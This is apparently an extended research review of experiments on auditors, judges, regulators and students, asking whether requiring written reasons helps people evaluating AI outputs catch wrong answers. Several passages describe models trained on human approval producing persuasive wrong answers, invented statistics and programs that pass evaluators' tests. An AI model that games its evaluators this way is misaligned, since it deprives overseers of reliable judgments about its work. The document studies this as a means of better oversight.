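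The balanced memo was no better than the supporting one, which weakens the case for making evaluators write both sides. The supporting memo may have done well here because most of the points its writers chose were negative and the company had serious problems. A supporting memo could do more harm when the first impression is wrong. Everyone wrote a memo, so the experiment cannot show whether writing one is better than writing nothing.

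A second group of 54 auditors, mostly managers, read the memos along with the original evidence. Among those who reviewed component memos, auditors with less experience of this kind of review still rated the weaknesses at 5.03 on average. More experienced auditors rated them at 3.79, about the same as reviewers of the other memos. An experienced reviewer with the evidence could therefore correct much of the damage.

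The annotation guidelines that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 resemble the component memo in that annotators score each response on several scales. A polished wrong answer can score well on every scale except correctness. Annotators would probably do better to identify the most serious fault first and give it more weight than the other scores.

### Judges who write before they decide

The most encouraging results come from judges. Liu reports in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018) that writing reasons before deciding made Chinese judges less influenced by an irrelevant fact about a defendant. An earlier version in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details.

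The 145 judges read about a woman who had chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or committed manslaughter. Some also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, and that another court would deal with the bribery. Liu randomly assigned the judges to decide directly, write reasons first, or wait at least a minute before deciding.

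| Procedure | Average sentence, no bribe | Average sentence, bribe | Difference | Time taken | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years | 206 seconds | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
| Wait first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

Writing reasons reduced the effect of the bribe on sentences by about three-quarters, though this reduction was only marginally significant. The bribe did not significantly affect conviction rates under any procedure. Waiting worked about as well as writing, so the benefit may have come from the extra time to think. In that case, an annotation project could get the same benefit more cheaply by requiring a pause, and would probably lose it if annotators had to write their reasons within the existing time limit.

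In a second case, a man had stolen from his co-workers, and some judges learned that he had recently served a sentence for theft. Chinese law treats this as a reason for a longer sentence. Learning of it added between 0.85 and 1.05 years under all three procedures. Writing therefore reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one, which suggests it helped judges tell the two apart. Tetlock and Boettger found the opposite among students, perhaps because no law specifies which facts to ignore when predicting grades. Evaluators of AI outputs may need similar guidance, such as an explicit rule that length and confidence do not count as evidence.

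Another experiment in the dissertation tested whether judges decide differently when they write their reasons before giving a verdict rather than after. In the case, a poor man had hit someone with his motorcycle while taking his pregnant wife to hospital. According to Liu, the law called for full compensation, although the case was close. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65% awarded full compensation, compared with 32% of those who gave their verdict first. The judges who gave their verdict first were also more confident (69% against 56%). The website put the verdict and the reasons on separate pages, so these judges had settled on a verdict before writing anything.

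In a further experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their anonymous reasoning. This made no visible difference, as 64% of that group awarded full compensation, compared with 62% of the others. However, only 54 judges took part, and anonymity may have removed most of the pressure of having an audience.

In the 2018 article, Liu also tested judges who left the writing to someone else, as many judges do with law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced bias. An annotator who chooses a verdict and asks a chatbot to write the reasons is doing something similar, and may end up with a worse verdict.

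### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Written reasons may not show that something improper influenced the verdict. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), Liu and Li report that judges swayed by factors they should have ignored could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. In *Precedents and Chinese Judges* (2021), Liu, Klöhn and Spamann found that earlier cases influenced judges who were not allowed to cite them as a basis for a decision. The judges rarely mentioned those cases in their reasons.

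Evaluators could likewise choose an answer because it sounds authoritative and then cite its accuracy as the reason. To detect this, reviewers would need to compare verdicts across many outputs, for example by checking whether an evaluator approves wrong answers more often when they sound confident.

Auditors can also use wording to reach the conclusion they prefer. Piercey, in *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?* (2006), found that auditors' risk assessments were more biased when expressed in words instead of numbers, yet the verbal assessments were easier to justify. An evaluator's claim that an answer is "largely accurate" is similarly easy to justify, because a reviewer would struggle to prove it wrong.

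People who expect criticism may write less. China Justice Observer reports that some Chinese judges keep their reasons short because longer ones make it easier for the parties and the appeal court to find mistakes. An annotation project that penalises errors in written reasons, but not vagueness, would give its annotators the same incentive to write less.

### What accountable regulators remember

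In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), Schillemans ran an experiment with 86 students, 77 regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about an organisation that went bankrupt, half of them pointing to mismanagement by its chief executive, and could not take notes or look back. They all rated the likelihood of mismanagement and then wrote a justification from memory. Because everyone wrote one, the experiment tested the effect of expecting an audience, not the effect of writing.

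Among the students and regulators, accountability had no effect, apparently because some participants missed the message that they would be held accountable. Schillemans made this message clearer to the legal professionals, telling some of them that they would have to answer to their peers and professors in person. Those who were told this spent more time on the task, remembered more of the evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer factual errors (p = 0.027), but they were no better at weighing the evidence for and against in their written reasoning.

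Students and regulators both gave more weight to the evidence they read last, and the effect was slightly larger among regulators. According to the article's abstract, accountability prevented this bias, but the results section gives figures only for recall, errors and reasoning style. Experience reduced factual errors. Students made twice as many as regulators, and only 8% of students made none, compared with almost half of the regulators.

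"Accuracy" in this experiment means remembering the evidence correctly. The evidence was evenly divided, so there was no correct verdict. An evaluator who can scroll back through an answer needs to remember less, but fewer factual errors would still make written reasons more useful to a reviewer.

### Accuracy and leniency in performance ratings

Managers who rate employees can also be too lenient or too harsh overall, or fail to distinguish between stronger and weaker performers. Schillemans cites an experiment by Mero and Motowidlo (1995) and a meta-analysis by Harari and Rudolph (2017) as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy.

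*The social context of accountability* reports less favourable results. In its experiment, accountable raters gave lower scores when they knew of their supervisor's low opinion. Some raters expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and some expected a reward for matching the true performance scores. Neither expectation made raters more accurate when they did not know the supervisor's view. Accountable raters who knew it also did worse on elevation, which measures how close a rater's overall average is to the true average.

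A rater can have poor elevation and still have good discrimination. If three employees deserve 3, 4 and 5, a rater who gives them 2, 3 and 4 is too harsh but has ranked them correctly.

Combining the two kinds of accountability helped. Raters who expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for accuracy did not process the information less carefully after hearing the supervisor's view. This is a reason to score evaluators' verdicts against gold labels as well as read their reasons.

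### What carries over to rating AI outputs

The experiments differ in ways that affect how much they reveal about misleading AI outputs.

| Experiment | Who read or heard the reasons | When participants gave reasons | Was anyone trying to mislead them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' memos (Agoglia and colleagues) | A more experienced auditor | Before rating the risks | No, although the case came from a company with a real fraud |
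| Auditors and managers (Duh and colleagues) | A manager, at an expected meeting | After the rating, in conversation | Possibly the client, but there was no correct answer |
| Judges (Liu) | The researcher, with law students as an expected audience in one test | Before or after the verdict, depending on the group | No |
| Regulators and legal professionals (Schillemans) | Peers and professors, in the successful test | After the verdict | No |
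| Performance raters (*The social context of accountability*) | A supervisor | After the rating | No |

The audit client's interest in approval carries over best to other kinds of evaluation. *Linguistic Delivery Style, Client Credibility, and Auditor Judgment* (2005) reports an experiment with 200 trained auditors in which a credible client and confident wording made an explanation seem more likely to be true and reduced the auditors' plans for further testing. However, none of the experiments on written reasons used explanations that training on earlier verdicts had made more convincing.

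The comparison between these professionals and annotators is weaker on training. The auditors who wrote memos had four years' experience on average, and their reviewers had almost nine. Judges know which facts the law allows them to consider. A crowd worker rating an answer about medicine or tax may not know what a serious error looks like, and cannot learn that by writing a reason. Specialist annotators should be closer to the professionals, at least within their own subjects.

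Annotators mostly do not face the legal liability that auditors do. According to *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* (2021), a main aim of the American standard on audit documentation was to reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits. Auditors therefore have a reason to write something defensible, whether or not it helps them reach the right answer. Annotators risk losing work instead, so they have a reason to satisfy whoever checks their text.

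The difference in working time is smaller in the experiments than in real life. An audit can take weeks, but Liu's judges spent about three to five minutes on the self-defence case, and Wen and colleagues allowed their evaluators three minutes for a reading question. The judges had only a short case summary to read, while the evaluators had a passage of several thousand words.

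## How putting reasons into words changes a judgment

The auditors in Koonce's study found an innocent explanation more believable after writing down how it could be true. Psychologists have found that putting reasons into words can change a judgment even when people expect nobody to read them. The judgment can get better or worse, and much seems to depend on what people have to write.

### Features that are easy to describe

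In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams and rated how much they liked each one. Expert tasters for *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, had ranked these jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to a teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the experimenters discarded the written reasons and then collected the ratings anonymously, so the students had no reader to please.

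The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for students who had written reasons. One explanation is that people notice qualities they can name, such as tartness or chunkiness, and give them too much weight. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people then adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply, even if those reasons were just the ones that came to mind.

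In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute resembles filling in an annotation form with several rating scales.

The jam result is weaker than its fame suggests. Expert ratings can't show whether a student is right about what they like. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* adds that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have remembered the jams poorly. In an early version, students who explained each jam right after tasting it agreed more with the experts, but only five students did this. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written.

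No large, direct replication of the jam experiment seems to exist. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014) discusses a related effect, that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. The original study found a drop of about 25 percentage points, and later estimates were smaller. Nalini Ambady found a similar pattern when people judged teachers from short video clips. Those who had to report their reasons were much less accurate than those who answered immediately, after a distraction or after a delay. Since the delay did no harm, reporting reasons seems to have reduced accuracy, rather than the extra time it took.

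In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) used a task closer to evaluating an AI output, because some of the material was only superficially good. People read pairs of stories and rated how well they matched. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and he promises never to attack hawks again. A good match has the same plot with different characters. For example, a country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles missed it. A superficial match has another bird and another hunter, but the bird gives away her feathers first and the hunter later kills her.

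In the larger experiment, 128 people rated eight pairs of stories on a scale from 1 to 5. One group spent three minutes writing reasons before each rating. The others wrote down what they remembered of the first story, did a crossword, or rated the pair immediately.

| Type of match | Immediate rating | After a crossword | After recalling a story | After writing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plot, different characters | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
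| Similar characters, different plot | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Writing reasons made the superficial matches look better, but not the good ones. The loss of discrimination between the two was small, and it was not statistically significant in an earlier experiment with 72 people. Combining the two experiments, Sieck and colleagues estimated a probability of about 97% that giving reasons reduces discrimination.

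People's written comparisons help explain the result. On average, they mentioned 27 similarities and only 3.5 differences across the eight pairs. Most similarities were single events, such as an attack, which are easier to describe than a whole plot. When people mentioned a shared plot, about 80% of their comparisons were vague, and a third of the claims were about pairs with different plots. An evaluator who writes that "the reasoning is sound" may be making the same kind of mistake.

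Everyone in the reasons group wrote before rating, so writing first did not protect them. They had no argument to copy either.

### Explaining how a claim could be true

In a separate line of research, researchers ask people to explain a possibility, whether or not they believe it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977). Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made participants think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

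Researchers found the same effect with elections, sporting events and people's predictions of their own success at anagrams. In a study by Anderson, people who had explained a social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this research and proposed that the process works roughly as follows:

1. The task draws attention to one possibility.
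2. To explain it, the person temporarily assumes that it is true.
3. That assumption changes how the person pictures the problem, what information he or she looks for, and how he or she interprets the evidence.
4. The person judges how well the possibility accounts for the evidence, and usually finds a good fit.
5. The person takes the good fit as a sign that the possibility is true, without giving the alternatives the same chance.

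Probability theory shows what is wrong with the last step. The odds that an answer is right, after seeing some evidence, are

odds before × P(evidence if the answer is right) / P(evidence if the answer is wrong)

Explaining why an answer is right draws an evaluator's attention to how often the supporting evidence appears with correct answers, rather than how often it also appears with wrong ones. Suppose 80% of correct answers come with a relevant quotation, but so do 80% of wrong ones. A quotation should then not change the evaluator's mind, because it is equally likely either way. Training on human approval can make such uninformative evidence more common.

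Hirt and Markman also describe a simpler explanation, in which people who have just explained a possibility find it easier to remember arguments for it. Both accounts predict more belief in whatever the person explained. Neither implies that the increase is larger for false claims. If evaluators had to explain why each output might be right, and their belief in correct and wrong outputs rose equally, they would only become more lenient. The experiments can't show whether the increase is larger for false claims, because their questions were mostly about events with no known outcome.

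Explaining a different outcome as well reduces the effect. Researchers had usually asked participants to explain the opposite outcome, but Hirt and Markman found in two experiments that explaining other alternatives also worked. Their participants then considered other possibilities that nobody had mentioned. A third experiment showed that the alternative's perceived plausibility matters. An evaluator of an open question might therefore benefit from explaining how another plausible answer could be right.

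### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Written reasons would be more useful to a reviewer if they reliably described what led to the verdict. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. Participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials, the researchers secretly gave them the face they had turned down and asked why they had chosen it.

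Participants often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, without noticing. The researchers found no differences in emotion, detail or confidence between these reasons and those given for real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were too embarrassed to say so.

The name "choice blindness" can make the effect sound broader than this experiment shows. Both faces may have been attractive, there was no correct answer, and participants had little at stake. An evaluator who has just found a false date in an answer would probably notice if a form recorded approval of it. An evaluator who only slightly prefers one of two fluent responses is more like the participants choosing between faces.

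An annotation project could test this by occasionally showing annotators the opposite of their recorded preference and asking them to explain it. If many explained it without objecting, reviewers would have good grounds to doubt what the reasons reveal. Mistaken beliefs about one's own choices may also affect later ones. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had people reach a face they wanted through an incorrect action. Many confidently rejected the face, and this changed their later preferences.

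### Writing a reason against one's own answer

The best-known evidence for asking people to write objections comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). People answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%.

In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally and ten after listing every reason they could think of for and against each option. They spent about three minutes on each question in the second set. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, while accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. Overconfidence, the difference between the two, fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. The drop in confidence was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not.

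The second experiment compared supporting and contradicting reasons. Each person first answered 30 questions without giving reasons. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote their reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their answer, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

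| Reason required | Accuracy, without → with | Confidence, without → with | Calibration error, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons changed almost nothing. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people think of such reasons anyway. The result also counts against the idea that any extra effort helps, since the supporting group had to write something too.

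Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contradicting reasons improved calibration, because that was the only statistically significant change. But calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment gives little basis for preferring one format to the other. Two findings still cast doubt on the mixed format. The objections people wrote alongside a supporting reason often just qualified it. And when another 44 people wrote a reason for each option before choosing, their calibration did not improve. They may have chosen privately before they started writing.

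Objections are also hard to write. Of the 66 people in the contradicting group, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded these 11, but the improvement was still significant with them included. An annotation project should expect a similar problem, perhaps a worse one if annotators are tired or hurried.

People did not make full use of the objections they wrote. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, confidence in an answer correlated at 0.56 with the combined strength of the reasons for it, but at 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it. The researchers think that writing objections lowered people's confidence overall, but that people still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be most sure of.

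Evaluators can therefore become better calibrated without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is right 63% of the time and always states 63% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but cannot tell which answers are wrong. If evaluators became equally less confident in all outputs, they would only become stricter.

### Asking people to justify a decision or say how they know

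Asking people for reasons without telling them which side to argue can also help. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) used an online experiment with 1,748 people to test several ways of getting people to think more carefully. The experiment used questions with tempting wrong answers, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. The answer is second, but many people say first.

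Asking people to justify their decisions improved their scores, as did a short training exercise on common biases, but making them wait did not. Liu's judges, however, benefited from waiting about as much as from writing. Waiting may help people get over a first reaction to a defendant without helping them solve a puzzle.

This is some of the clearest evidence that writing reasons can improve correctness. But in the race question, trying to explain a wrong answer exposes the mistake. Writing "I passed the person in second, so I am now where they were" leads to the right answer. Evaluators may still miss an error in a long AI answer after writing out their reasons, especially if the error depends on a fact they do not know.

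In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) showed 501 people 24 political headlines, half of them true, and asked how likely they would be to share each story, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely). Before each rating, about half the participants had to "explain how you know that the headline is true or false".

| Headlines | Willingness to share, no explanation | Willingness to share, after explaining |
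|---|---|---|
| True | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False | 2.11 | 1.79 |

People who did not have to explain were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Explaining made people less willing to share false headlines but not true ones, which fits the scrutiny hypothesis. Of those who did not explain, 57% said they would be at least fairly likely to share one or more false headlines, compared with 39% of those who did.

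Fazio did not ask whether participants believed the headlines. Some may have believed a headline but decided not to share it when they could not explain how they knew it was true. Others may have taken the request for an explanation as a hint that accuracy mattered. Fazio suggests that the pause itself could also have helped, but the experiment had no group that paused without explaining. *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020) measured belief and reports that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

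The effect was about half as large for false headlines that participants had seen earlier in the experiment (a fall of 0.22 points, compared with 0.42 for new ones). Annotators often judge many outputs from the same model, so they may see the same false claim several times. If the pattern holds for annotators, requiring an explanation would help most the first time they see a claim.

### Which judgments had correct answers

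Only some of these experiments measured whether people got something right.

| Experiment | What people judged | Was there a correct answer? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Schooler | Jams and courses they preferred | No, only expert opinion | Less agreement with experts |
| Sieck and colleagues | How well stories matched | Partly, because the researchers had designed better and worse matches | Higher ratings and slightly worse discrimination |
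| Ross and colleagues | How likely an event was | No known outcome | More belief in the event they explained |
| Johansson and colleagues | Which face was more attractive | No | People justified choices they had not made |
| Koriat and colleagues | Their own answers to general-knowledge questions | Yes | Better calibration, with no significant gain in accuracy |
| Isler and colleagues | Their own answers to trick questions | Yes | More correct answers |
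| Fazio | Whether to share a headline | Yes, but people did not say whether they thought it was true | Less willingness to share false headlines |

In the two experiments with the most objective measures of accuracy, people judged their own answers, whereas an evaluator judges someone else's, often with an argument attached. The experiments most favourable to writing reasons therefore differ somewhat from the task of judging an AI output.

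### One wrong answer and three prompts

Suppose an AI model is asked about a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. It answers that the price ends where it began, because the two changes are equal and opposite. That is wrong, because a price of £100 rises to £120 and then falls by 20% of £120, which is £24, to £96. An evaluator who is unsure about the answer could receive any of three prompts.

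To answer **"Why is this right?"**, the evaluator has to assume that the answer is correct. The obvious reply is that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out, which the evaluator can take directly from the output. If Koehler is right, writing this should make the answer seem more likely to be true. Koriat and colleagues found that supporting reasons made no difference, but their participants had already chosen an answer and probably had a reason in mind. This prompt may therefore do more harm before a verdict than after one, contrary to the usual advice to write the justification first.

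The question "Why did you decide so?" does not favour either verdict, but it is about the evaluator rather than the price. An evaluator could honestly answer "The explanation was clear and logical" without having checked anything, and the experiment with faces suggests that this may not be the real reason. Another evaluator might work through an example to justify the verdict and arrive at £96, much as people did better on trick questions when they had to justify their answers. Fazio's wording, "how you know", is probably safer because it calls for grounds and leaves open whether the claim is true.

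**"What would show this is wrong?"** prompts evaluators to think of a test. An evaluator might reply "a starting price that ends up somewhere else" and can try £100 in a few seconds. The same test would confirm a correct answer of £96, so the prompt need not make evaluators stricter. "Why is this wrong?" presupposes a fault, and by Koehler's reasoning it could make people doubt correct answers as well. Chung found that counterarguments made accurate audit judgments less accurate, which suggests the same danger.

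No known experiment has compared these three prompts on the same outputs. Koriat and colleagues came closest by comparing supporting reasons, opposing reasons and no reasons, but their opposing prompt asked for an argument rather than a test. The third prompt also depends on whether the evaluator can think of a test that the output would fail. Almost anyone can think to try a price of £100, but finding such a test can be much harder in programming. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were already looking for ways to show that a program was wrong, and after the model was trained, its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote.

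## When the output supplies the reasons

An evaluator asked for reasons normally has to think of some. But many AI outputs come with an argument, which the evaluator can simply reword. The resulting justification may be specific and well written even though the evaluator checked nothing, like the one in Wen and colleagues' study that cited invented statistics.

### How the argument gets into the box

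Suppose an evaluator has a company's annual report and must judge an AI's answer to the question "Did sales rise in 2025?" The AI answers yes and quotes a sentence from the report, "Sales grew by 8%." The sentence is real, but it refers to 2024, and sales fell in 2025. The evaluator could go wrong like this:

1. The evaluator reads the answer and the argument before forming an opinion.
2. The argument draws attention to one sentence in the report.
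3. The evaluator looks up that sentence, finds it and stops searching.
4. The evaluator approves the answer.
5. Asked for a reason, the evaluator writes, "The report says that sales grew by 8%."

Typing that reason takes about 12 seconds. A reviewer comparing it with the output could not tell whether the evaluator had been careless, because someone who had carefully checked a correct answer might write the same thing.

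A requirement could interrupt this sequence in several places. Evaluators could be required to give their own answer before seeing the AI's argument, or to cite evidence that the output does not mention. Software could show each quotation in its original context. Evaluators could also be required to give the best reason for answering "no", which would lead them to look for a fall in sales.

The argument may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility to people from its faithfulness to the model's decision process. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful, so an evaluator who finds the argument convincing has learned little about whether the model used a reliable method.

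### How persuasive current models are

Early research on this problem focused on tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of which errors the outputs contained. A confident style can therefore mislead annotators even when they use a checklist of errors. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes outputs more assertive.

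More recent work suggests that the number of claims matters more than a forceful tone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for policy positions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a neutral conversation, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

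The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so a forceful style does not explain their advantage.

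People were also poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The persuasive effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up, typically ten months later. This fading offers little protection in annotation, where evaluators give their verdicts within minutes.

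These were conversations about political opinions, not evaluations of answers that were right or wrong. But if the number of claims has a similar effect on evaluators, a long answer gives them more to check and more to write about. An evaluator with three minutes has 15 seconds for each claim in a 12-claim answer, but can fill the justification box by writing about any one of them. The experiments used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since released more capable ones.

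### What explanations do to reliance

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more persuasive explanations lead people to make worse decisions. They recruited 320 people and recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants saw facts about a person and decided whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group got no explanation of the prediction, while the others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

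The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and neither did the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Explanations did affect reliance, but neutral ones increased it the most compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Reliance appeared to level off for extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. People also took much longer to respond to those explanations.

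An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy did not improve even though people relied more on a mostly accurate AI. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. If the AI is right with probability a, then

change in accuracy = a × (rise in reliance on correct predictions) − (1 − a) × (rise in reliance on wrong predictions)

Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any prediction. Their accuracy rises by 2 points if the AI is right 70% of the time, stays the same at 50%, and falls by 2 points at 30%. Explanations can therefore look harmless, or even helpful, in a study with a mostly accurate AI while making people no better at spotting its mistakes.

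The same arithmetic may apply to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice (p = 0.387), so there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

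Marusich and colleagues' explanations were persuasive but honest, in that each one supported the model's actual prediction. They note that Danry and colleagues (2025) found deceptive explanations more persuasive than accurate ones. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study also received feedback after every decision, which evaluators rarely get. Education is not a reliable defence, since the people whose plausibility ratings shifted in *Arguments that Alter Minds* all had at least an undergraduate education and near-perfect approval rates on the recruitment website.

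### Explanations and the evidence behind them

An explanation can help people judge an answer if it makes mistakes easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes experiments in which an AI solved mazes. A highlighted path through the maze was easier to check than a written explanation, which people had to read and then match to the maze. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), explanations reduced overreliance in these experiments only when checking them took less effort than solving the task independently. Checking a prose argument about a long document often takes at least as much effort as doing the task independently, and an evaluator can paraphrase the argument much faster than check it.

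Explanations may also discourage people from opening the evidence. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They had five minutes per claim and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others an explanation of its uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage showing its certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

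| Explanation shown | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | d′ | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were much less likely to open all the evidence, but they told correct predictions from incorrect ones about as well as people who saw no explanations. The groups' d′ values, which measure this ability and were calculated from the group averages, are almost identical. People who saw explanations used slightly more predictions of both kinds, but the differences in reliance were not statistically significant. Some said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

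This result is more encouraging for explanations, but it may not hold for outputs optimised to mislead. The explanations came from a model that had not been trained on participants' approval, and there were only four wrong predictions. If people open less evidence because an explanation seems sufficient, they are more vulnerable when the explanation misrepresents that evidence. Participants also treated statistics as a sign of credibility, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names.

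### When people have to write their own reasons

These experiments varied what people read but not what they had to write. No known experiment varies both. Such an experiment could give some evaluators a neutral argument and others a persuasive one, and require half of each group to write reasons. Two recent experiments tested a writing requirement for people evaluating AI outputs, but did not vary the type of output.

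Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran the closest direct test of written justifications. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones included a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of results and an unsuitable structure. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion and another 64 to also justify each decision briefly.

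| Requirement | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.31 |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and slightly more sound ones, although the increase was not statistically significant. Based on a rough calculation from group averages, they became much better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. Acceptance fell significantly for all four types of flaw. This is strong evidence for the scrutiny hypothesis in a setting where the AI supplied material students could copy.

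Some students did copy the AI's reasons. When they accepted the unsuitable structure, for instance, they often repeated the AI's claim that it would improve flow or readability. The most common reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were vague approvals such as "worth adding". Requiring reasons helped on average even though many of them were poor, so the quality of a written reason may be a bad guide to whether asking for it was useful.

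Students also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the fabricated theory mentioned that it might be false. Many objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 gave no other reason. Those 18 might well have accepted a fabricated theory that supported their argument, and training on human approval could lead a model to produce such theories.

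Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of writing from the effect of extra time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without. A strict time limit could remove some or all of the benefit. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, though general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too. The students knew their own drafts, unlike an annotator new to the material. GPT-4.1 wrote the flawed suggestions as instructed, without learning which ones earlier students had accepted.

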